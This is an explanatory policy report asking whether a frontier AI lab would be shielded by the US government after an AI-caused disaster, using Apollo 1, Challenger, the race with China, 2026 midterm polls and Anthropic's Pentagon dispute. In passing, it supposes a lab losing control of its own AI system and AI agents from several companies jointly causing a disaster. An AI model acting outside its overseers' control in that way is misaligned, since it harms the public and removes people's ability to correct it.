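# Would privately run frontier AI be protected as a national priority after a disaster?

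## What protected state programs after disasters, and how AI labs differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, these models are trained by private companies called frontier labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some dangerous technologies have survived fatal accidents because a government wanted to keep them. It is unclear whether the US government would protect a frontier lab in the same way after a disaster, meaning an event that investigators trace to an AI system and that kills many people or does damage on a national scale. The AI failures of 2026 did not meet this definition and count only as incidents.

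Protection is government action or restraint that secures one or more of four outcomes: the technology continues, the company that makes it survives, the company's losses are covered by someone else or capped by law, and the schedule holds. A government can secure some of these outcomes without the others. It can let a lab go bankrupt while its engineers, data centers and models pass to a competitor, so that the technology continues but the company does not. It can also keep a lab solvent while forbidding it to release anything for two years. Shareholders care most about the company's survival and losses, while a general who wants the best available model cares about the technology and the schedule, and may not mind who supplies it.

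### Apollo 1 and Challenger

The American space program supplies two well-documented cases. NASA, the federal space agency, ran the Apollo program to land people on the Moon. On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, during a launch pad rehearsal in Florida. James Webb, who headed NASA, said afterwards that such an accident was "not going to be permitted to stop the program", in a statement NASA has since republished. According to the dates in American Spacecraft's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, the first crewed Apollo flight launched on 11 October 1968, a little over twenty months after the fire.

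In January 1968, a Senate committee assessed the fire's effects in a report excerpted in NASA's *Effects of the Apollo 204 Accident on Schedule and Cost*. The estimated cost of the whole program had risen by $472 million, or about 2%, to $23.19 billion, largely because the launches were now spread over a longer period. NASA's budget for the year did not change immediately, since savings from the suspended flights offset the new costs. The committee judged that the fire had made a moon landing before 1970 less likely but still possible. Astronauts landed in July 1969, within the deadline, even though the program had lost most of two years.

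North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, also kept its work, though with more difficulty. Apollo Explorer's copy of *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's official history, says Senator Walter Mondale raised an earlier critical review of the company, implying that NASA had considered replacing it. North American replaced the president of its space division, and NASA replaced its own spacecraft manager. In 1972 the company and its successor firms settled out of court with the three widows, who had accused the builders of negligence. Two received $150,000 each and the third about twice as much.

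The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission blamed a faulty joint in a solid-fuel booster made by the company Morton Thiokol. The next shuttle flew thirty-two months later, in September 1988.

Thiokol's settlement with NASA, which Congress's auditors describe in GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1988), was mild. The estimated cost of the booster contract rose from $594.1 million to $1,367 million. Of the new total, $505.1 million was for investigating the Challenger accident, redesigning the joints and replacing or reworking hardware. NASA reimbursed that part in full but paid no profit on it. Thiokol gave up $10 million of its fee, on condition that NASA never formally find it responsible or liable. Even after that reduction, the most it could earn under the contract rose from $84.4 million to $86 million. NASA had considered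 harsher remedies, including making Thiokol replace the lost boosters, and perhaps the orbiter, at its own expense. NASA officials told the auditors that they had privately concluded the company was culpable. They settled because the outcome of a lawsuit was uncertain and a long one might harm the space program.

Four of the bereaved families settled jointly with the government and Thiokol for a total of $7.735 million, of which Thiokol paid 60% and the government 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Challenger Settlements Disclosed*. Time reported that the families waived any further claims against NASA and its contractors in exchange.

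The shuttle returned with a smaller role after the Challenger disaster. In a statement dated 15 August 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986), President Ronald Reagan ordered a new orbiter to replace Challenger and said NASA would stop launching private satellites. This abandoned an original aim of the shuttle, which was to pay for itself by carrying commercial cargo, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Reagan Orders Shuttle, Limits NASA Mission*.

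In both cases the technology continued, the company survived and the government paid most of the cost of repair. The schedules suffered most. These accidents are a limited guide to AI because of their scale, as both killed small crews who had chosen to fly. Weeks before the fire, Grissom had told an interviewer that he hoped an accident would not delay the program. The victims of an AI disaster would mostly be people who had accepted no such risk, and the public might be far less patient as a result.

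### The conditions that did the shielding

Two accidents at one agency cannot settle which circumstances mattered most. They do show how several of them worked.

The most visible protection was that each program had a sponsor, a government body that funds a program, answers for it and defends it before the legislature. NASA's funding continued after the flights stopped. It ordered Thiokol to suspend motor production a week after the Challenger accident, but later reimbursed the company for costs that included keeping people with critical skills through the stoppage, according to GAO. The engineers who had to fix the booster were therefore still on the payroll.

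A sponsor can also shape the inquiry. Within a day of the Apollo fire, Webb and his deputy set up a review board made up mostly of NASA employees. NASA officials asked leading members of Congress to hold off a full investigation until the board had finished, and the House subcommittee waited. The Senate committee held its early sessions behind closed doors and then published them. The board reported severe findings on 5 April, less than ten weeks after the fire, but by then NASA and North American were already making changes. According to Apollo Explorer, Representative John Wydler told Webb in May that the committee had been too easy on NASA for years and that the agency was now getting more criticism than it deserved. Lawmakers who have funded a program share some of the blame for its failures, which probably makes them slower to end it. NASA had less control in 1986, when a presidential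 commission ran the inquiry, but the shuttle program still survived.

The lack of a rival supplier protected the companies more than the technology. Morton Thiokol was the only maker of the shuttle's reusable boosters, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Firm to Waive Profit on Shuttle Booster Repairs*. Any penalty heavy enough to cripple Thiokol would have grounded the shuttle, and NASA's fear of a long court fight is consistent with its dependence on the company.

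Satellites, unlike crews, could be launched on ordinary rockets. The Air Force had bought some of these rockets over NASA's objections, and without them the Defense Department would have had no alternative when the shuttle stopped flying, according to *What Next for NASA*, a 1986 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Reagan kept the shuttle's crewed missions, which no other American vehicle could fly, and handed its commercial launches to private firms. This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison, because the vehicle, the accident and the sponsor were the same in both cases.

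NASA's programs also survived partly because no major customer could go elsewhere. NASA itself was the customer for the Moon landing and for most of the shuttle's crewed work. A pause of twenty or thirty-two months delayed that work and cost NASA money, but it lost very little income. If the shuttle had depended on fees from satellite owners, as its planners once intended, the same pause might have ended the program.

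Legal immunity helped protect NASA. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, so no jury could drain NASA's budget or force it to sell its launch pads. The contractors had much less protection, which is why North American's successors paid the Apollo widows and Thiokol paid the larger share to the Challenger families. These payments were small compared with the contracts because only three people died in the Apollo fire and seven on Challenger, so the cases don't show what would happen with thousands of claimants.

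The last condition people usually cite is a goal that the public shared, but the evidence for this is weaker than commonly believed. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects polls showing that throughout the 1960s most Americans did not think Apollo was worth its cost. The one exception was a poll at the time of the landing, when only 53% said the result justified the expense. Between 45% and 60% thought the government was spending too much on space. The shuttle had more support, with steady majorities calling it a good investment.

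Apollo had a goal that political leaders supported and the public tolerated. President John F. Kennedy told Webb in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and that only getting to the Moon ahead of the Russians could justify the money. This suggests that a program can survive without enthusiasm if leaders believe a rival would gain if it ended.

### Where a frontier lab stands

The table compares the two space programs with an American frontier lab. It leaves out labs in other countries, some of which have closer ties to a state.

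| | Apollo and the shuttle | American frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The federal government, with private builders under contract | Founders, investors and, at listed companies, public shareholders |
| Who funds it? | Congress, through NASA's budget | Investors and paying customers; at Google and Meta, other lines of business too |
| Who could replace it? | Nobody for crewed flight; other rockets for satellites | Several competing labs |
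| Who uses it? | NASA and the military; until 1986, satellite owners as well | Businesses, consumers and government agencies, many of which can switch |
| Who can sue over harm? | Few people, and mainly the contractors | Anyone with a claim that a court will hear |
| Who can order it to stop? | NASA, the president or Congress | The company itself, federal departments acting under separate laws, and courts |

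Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have no sponsor in NASA's sense. Federal agencies buy from AI labs and test their models, but no agency is responsible for covering a lab's payroll through a long stop or explaining its failures to Congress. These companies differ in how they are funded and owned. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google and Meta have long been public companies with large businesses besides AI, while xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June.

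AI labs differ from NASA most sharply in their dependence on customers. Anthropic charges mostly by use and warns in its prospectus that some large customers could reduce or end their spending, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Halting flights saved NASA some money in the short run, but a company that charges by use would lose most of its revenue on the first day if all its models were halted.

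Each AI lab is also easier to replace than Thiokol was. Anthropic has made a similar argument about one narrow skill, finding flaws in software. In June 2026, the government objected that users might get around the safeguards on one of the company's models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the abilities at issue were widely available from other models, including one of OpenAI's. That was a reasonable defense against that objection. After a disaster, though, an official who believed that competitors could do the same work would have less reason to rescue the company at fault, and could let it fail, expecting frontier AI to continue without it.

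The June episode also shows how a government order can lead a lab to shut down its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed an export control, which requires a government license before a product or technology reaches foreign persons, including those inside the country. The order barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because it also covered the company's own foreign employees, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export control powers of its kind. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

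The eighteen-day halt was much shorter than Apollo's twenty months, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, so the episode cannot show whether a lab would survive a stop that long. It does show that the government can halt a lab's product without having a sponsor's duty to get the work going again. By contrast, when NASA ordered Thiokol to stop making motors, NASA itself needed Thiokol to start again. Another department, Defense, had already acted against Anthropic earlier in the year by naming it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its contracts. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) attributes the finding to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

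In their legal exposure, the labs resemble the contractors more than the agency. Advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). No such suit yet involves victims of an AI disaster. Anthropic has told investors that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). After the Challenger disaster, Thiokol's share of the payments to four families was $4.6 million, and the government paid for the redesign. AI labs have no standing arrangement for sharing settlements or for having the government pay for a redesign.

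The remaining factor is the goal. Frontier labs have no goal as definite as a Moon landing before 1970, and their products serve many private purposes. The closest match to what sustained Apollo is the argument that stopping or slowing American AI would give China a strategic lead. Like Kennedy's reasoning about the Moon, this argument can work without public enthusiasm if leaders believe it. But it is an argument for keeping the technology in American hands, and several American companies can make it, so it gives less reason to protect any one of them.

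## The race with China as an argument against stopping

American officials have used the race argument, the claim that a pause in American AI would hand China a strategic lead, mainly against new regulation. Nobody has yet had to use it on behalf of a company after a disaster. To protect a frontier lab in that position, the argument needs four premises:

1. China would keep developing frontier AI while the United States stopped.
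2. Losing the lead would cost the United States a great deal.
3. The government could not confine the stop to the lab at fault.
4. The people deciding would rank the cost of a lost lead above the harm the disaster had done.

Without the third premise, the argument protects the technology but not the company that caused the disaster.

### Who makes the argument

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to speed up the industry. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), it promoted faster infrastructure permits, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI technology. It also backed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That policy matters after a disaster because an open-weight model stays in use even if its maker goes bankrupt.

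President Trump made the race argument bluntly in September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports the remark and a post from the next day, in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The post also described a conspiracy against AI and data centers that pleased only China. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report, says he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics.

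Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told CNN that if Congress held "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Many people would demand such a session after a disaster.

Trump presents the race as a contest to win. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made a more careful case for leading it, as a safety measure, when Trump put him in charge of a White House task force on AI in October. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." He said coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, while being first would make it easier to deal with them.

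### Would China continue?

No agreement obliges China to stop if the United States does, but the two governments have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses "AI".

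The channel is still mostly a promise. The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that four days after the announcement, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

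AI came up again when the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump favored wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, according to *Доналд Тръмп* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, but it relied on the Chinese account, before Washington had published its own. The article reported no major breakthrough.

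These talks weaken the premise a little. After a disaster, an American president who wanted a pause could use them to propose that China pause too, and Xi's public statements would make a flat refusal awkward. But nothing commits him to accept. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. China probably would not fight for access to advanced chips if it planned to leave them idle.

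The effect of a stop depends on the size of the American lead and on how fast Chinese labs advance during it. Suppose the lead is L months, the stop lasts S months, and Chinese labs advance at a fraction r of their normal pace. The lead afterwards is L − rS, which falls to zero when S reaches L/r. If the lead were six months and Chinese labs kept their full pace, a six-month stop would erase it. If a chip shortage held them to half that pace, the same lead would last a year.

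Trump said the United States was ahead but not by how much, so it is unclear which stops his argument rules out. The halt of two Anthropic models in June lasted eighteen days. Even if it had covered all work at every American lab, it would have shortened the lead by less than three weeks. A twenty-month stop, like Apollo's, would erase any shorter lead unless Chinese labs also slowed down.

The race with China is also a weaker argument against halting sales than against halting development. The lead over China comes from developing new models, and a lab can in principle go on training the next one while the government keeps the current one off the market. The government could therefore punish a company quite severely without helping China much. But a lab that cannot sell its models may soon be unable to pay for training.

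### What would a lost lead cost?

The claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" depends on the race having a finish line and on whoever crosses it first keeping the advantage. If both are true, even a short delay near the finish could be ruinous. If AI is more like aircraft or computing, where countries have fallen behind and caught up again, a country that stopped briefly would lose some exports and some military advantage for a while. Trump has not said what the finish line for AI would be, as the Moon landing was for Apollo, and experts disagree about whether there is one.

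Clayton's version is easier to defend because it doesn't require the race to have an end. A country with the best models can discover their dangers and prepare for them before an adversary has the same capability. But a disaster at an American lab would make this reasoning harder to defend, because the leading lab would also have caused the damage. Much would depend on the cause. If foreign agents stole an American model and attacked a power grid with it, Clayton could say that the country needed stronger defenses and better models to build them with. If a lab lost control of its own system, being first would look like the source of the danger.

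The administration's conduct suggests that it does not put the lead over China above every other goal. In a November interview with Fox News, Trump sounded open to letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers in two or three years, once newer chips had overtaken them, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The same report says he had put off tougher chip limits. Asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." His Commerce Department tightened the rules that same week, so the evidence is mixed. Still, by delaying chip controls for the sake of a good summit, Trump is already giving up some of the lead for another goal, and he could do the same to calm the public after a disaster.

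### Could the government stop one lab and leave the rest?

The administration argues strongly for beating China, but twice in 2026 it restricted one American lab and let its competitors carry on. The June export control covered two Anthropic models, and the supply-chain risk designation was aimed at Anthropic alone. A federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September, though Franzen notes that Anthropic sought a rehearing in October.

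The reaction of David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, supports the same conclusion. When Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI development should slow down, Sacks replied "go ahead" and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO. He may only have been calling their bluff. Even so, someone who believed the race argument applied to each company would have said that a slowdown at two leading labs would help China, and Sacks did not.

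Sacks also told the labs that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton has said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. So two of the president's main AI advisers believe in the race with China and expect labs to answer for damage in court. Neither has suggested that the government should cover a lab's losses.

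In the same interview Clayton compared AI with aviation, where the government promoted both the industry and its safety. Aviation regulators can ground one type of aircraft while the rest keep flying. If Clayton follows this comparison, he would respond to a disaster by stopping a model or a company rather than the whole industry.

Stopping one lab would also reduce the country's lead much less than a general stop would. If the lab at fault has the best American model and its nearest American competitor is G months behind, the national lead shrinks by at most G months as long as the competitors keep working. For illustration, if the United States led China by eight months and the top two American labs were two months apart, the country would still be six months ahead, however long the first lab stayed shut. The argument that stopping one lab would mean losing the race gets stronger as G grows.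 A lab far ahead of its American competitors, with a Chinese lab close behind them, could fairly make that argument, but no single lab can while several American labs are close in capability.

A stop would sometimes be hard to confine to one lab. Investigators might trace the disaster to a training method that every lab uses. They might need months to identify the system responsible, or find that agents from several companies had each played a part. Officials would then have to choose between halting the whole industry and letting all of it continue, and the race argument would be at its strongest. The lab at fault might survive because its competitors were also under suspicion.

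### Would leaders put the lead above the harm?

Trump's statements from September are weaker evidence than they seem of how he would weigh a large harm against a lost lead, because he was denying that the harm would happen. He said the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world, according to Broadband Breakfast and The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A disaster would make that position very hard to keep. He might then decide that the lead was still worth more, but nothing he said in September commits him to that.

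As Trump flew to Shenzhen in November, technical outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency's communications network. The Business Times' *Trump lands in China for historic three-way meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) linked the outages to worries about AI, because newly discovered software flaws now require constant patching, and said they had put the administration on the defensive. The outages fell far short of a disaster as defined here, but they were starting to overshadow a summit with China's leader, so events at home can draw attention away from the rivalry with China.

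Congress as well as the president would have a say, because any protection that needed a new law or new money would require its approval. Its members watch voters' opinions closely.

### What voters think

The ideal poll would ask people to choose between safety rules and staying ahead of China, but the main surveys from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 reported no results for such a question. They asked voters whether AI would help or harm society, how much it mattered to their vote and whether they wanted a data center nearby. Their answers do not show how they would respond if a president told them after a disaster that a pause would let China win.

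The answers do show that the public is suspicious of AI. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). NDTV Profit reports a higher figure, two-thirds, from the NBC exit poll. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, lists results for three states, ranging from 55% in Mississippi to 58% in Ohio. The national figure could be higher than in those states, but six in ten seems the safer estimate.

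How much voters cared about AI depends heavily on the poll question. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP poll, only about a quarter called AI crucial. When a New York Times/Siena poll in October asked for the single most important issue, fewer than 1% chose AI and data centers, according to the Cato Institute, which also cites a Gallup poll ranking them tenth of eleven issues. These results are compatible because someone can rate AI as a major concern and still put the cost of living first, which about nine in ten voters in the AP poll called crucial or major.

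The figure below 1% is probably the least useful of these for judging a lab's position after a disaster, because it comes from a year in which AI had not killed large numbers of people. The share who already expect AI to do more harm than good is a better guide to how willing the public would be to listen to a company's excuses.

### Data centers and AI accidents

The clearest votes on anything related to AI were about data centers. There were 47 measures to restrict them on ballots around the country, according to a count reported in WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Forty-four communities had voted against the data centers, one had voted for them and two were still counting. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where residents rejected a narrow measure that would have required public hearings before the local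 government approved large industrial projects. Ohio communities passed nearly half of the successful measures, some by huge margins, and Perry approved its restrictions with 87% of the vote.

These results don't show what voters think about AI safety. People in Ohio worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water, and about officials who had not been open about the projects, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Angela Huffman, who helped organize opposition in Upper Sandusky, told reporters she was not against artificial intelligence. Someone who wants strict safety rules for AI may also be happy to have a data center nearby.

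Attitudes toward AI and toward local data centers overlap. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. The poll doesn't show which opinion came first. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed a new data center in their area, but they still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

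That Republican opposition is the nearest thing to a test of the race argument among voters. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Trump, who had told them that the campaign against data centers pleased only China and that communities rejecting them would become "backwards and poor". Many of his supporters still opposed data centers near their homes. The test is loose, because a person can want America to win the race and still want the data center built in another town. But it suggests that an appeal to beat China is much less persuasive to people who bear the burdens themselves, and after a disaster many people would bear very large ones.

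Local opposition also threatens the labs' schedules. The Ohio votes mostly won't affect projects that already have permits or are under construction, according to WVXU, but they will make later ones harder. A group called Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a statewide ban on large data centers. If an AI disaster happened during such a campaign, opponents whose arguments had been about water and electricity would have a much more frightening one to use against every lab that needed the computing power.

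### The two funding networks

The AI industry also sought influence by spending on elections through two rival networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The networks backed candidates in both parties. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and federal preemption, in which federal law would displace state law so that one set of rules applies nationwide. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

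NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a lower combined total of $79 million from an independent tracker of House and Senate races. The totals may differ because the tracker does not count some spending.

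Leading the Future had the higher win rate, 85% against 59%, but this overstates its success because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would very likely have won anyway. The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

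The network's main success had come in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending replaced one opponent with another. The spending also provoked protests from OpenAI's employees, and after the race Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million.

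Winning candidates also didn't always support what their donors wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids".

This is a poor record for an industry that might one day need a rescue. If a lab's political allies withdraw their support when voters are only uneasy, few of them are likely to vote for indemnification, a government promise to pay the lab's losses, after a disaster. Public First, whose donors include people at Anthropic, might not help either. Its stated purpose is stricter regulation, and a disaster at any lab would strengthen the case for that.

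### How much the election changes

Democrats won both the House and the Senate, giving Trump an opposition Congress for his last two years. They will be able to investigate, bargain over spending and block nominees. They will also control the committees that question executives after a disaster. Several of the winners have strong views on AI, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

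Some observers think all this will make little difference. The Cato Institute argues that voters were thinking mainly about the economy and that broad new rules would face opposition from a White House committed to self-regulation. It expects federal debate to stall and the states to become more active. Trump can veto any bill. Most legislation also needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Investors also appear relaxed, and analysts expect spending on AI to remain strong in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

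They are probably right about federal law in the near future, because a divided government has trouble passing anything controversial. But that would also make a rescue difficult. A cap on damages, a federal fund for victims or a loan to keep a bankrupt lab running would normally need an act of Congress, and from January 2027 that means Democratic votes in both chambers. Trump could decide on his own authority not to order a stop, but he could not pay a lab's legal bills that way, and a lab facing thousands of lawsuits might need the money more than permission to continue.

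## What government contracts do and do not protect

A lab with few reliable allies in Congress might still find some in the agencies that use its models. If an agency builds its work around a product and discovers that replacing it would take a long time, it has its own reasons to keep the supplier going. After an accident, its officials can tell the White House and Congress that they need the company. NASA's mild settlement with its booster maker, Thiokol, fits this pattern.

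A government contract protects a supplier most when the agency has no other source, when a new supplier would need a long time to qualify, and when the product is built into classified systems that few outsiders are allowed to access. Anthropic met all these conditions at the Defense Department at the start of 2026, but by October the department had stopped using its products.

### What the labs sell to the government

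American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, announced a deal to offer all three branches Claude Gov, a version for government users.

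These sums are small for a frontier lab. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. The contract's $200 million ceiling is about 0.3% of that, or half as much if the Pentagon spread the money evenly over the two years. If a disaster drove away a lab's commercial customers, a contract of this size would do almost nothing to keep the lab solvent. The contract's value is mainly political, because it gives some officials a stake in the company's work.

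Losing the government's approval can cost far more than losing the contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions imposed on it in 2026 could cut that year's revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", largely because they extended to companies that do business with the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the restrictions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it needed to show the court it had been harmed, but even a much smaller loss would exceed the contract's value.

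The military's AI suppliers have changed since then. OpenAI said it had signed a deal with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic broke down, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 2026 military users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on Maven, an intelligence analysis and targeting system built by Palantir. In June, the Pentagon was testing Google's models, among others, as replacements for Anthropic's, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic may still sell to civilian agencies.

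### The dispute over terms

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. Both bans had been in its terms for military users from the start.

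The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations could use its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that view for the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but argues that military planners face too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs, not only Anthropic, to accept the same terms.

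On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat shows why dependence may not protect a supplier. An agency that badly needs a product can try to force the company to provide it, which secures the technology without helping the company.

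Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to do so. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to the military. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week.

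### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March under two laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the company had to challenge the designation under each law in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sensitive military information systems | Information technology across federal procurement |
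| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where did Anthropic sue? | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not fit the law's definition of a risk. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. By then the government had largely dropped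 Michael's claim and relied on a loss of trust.

Lin also found the government's behavior hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms without saying anything in public.

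Her ruling protected the company's other business more than its Pentagon work. It blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, so even a complete victory in court would not have won the contract back.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court could apply the same reasoning to a lab seeking relief after a disaster, particularly if American troops were fighting at the time.

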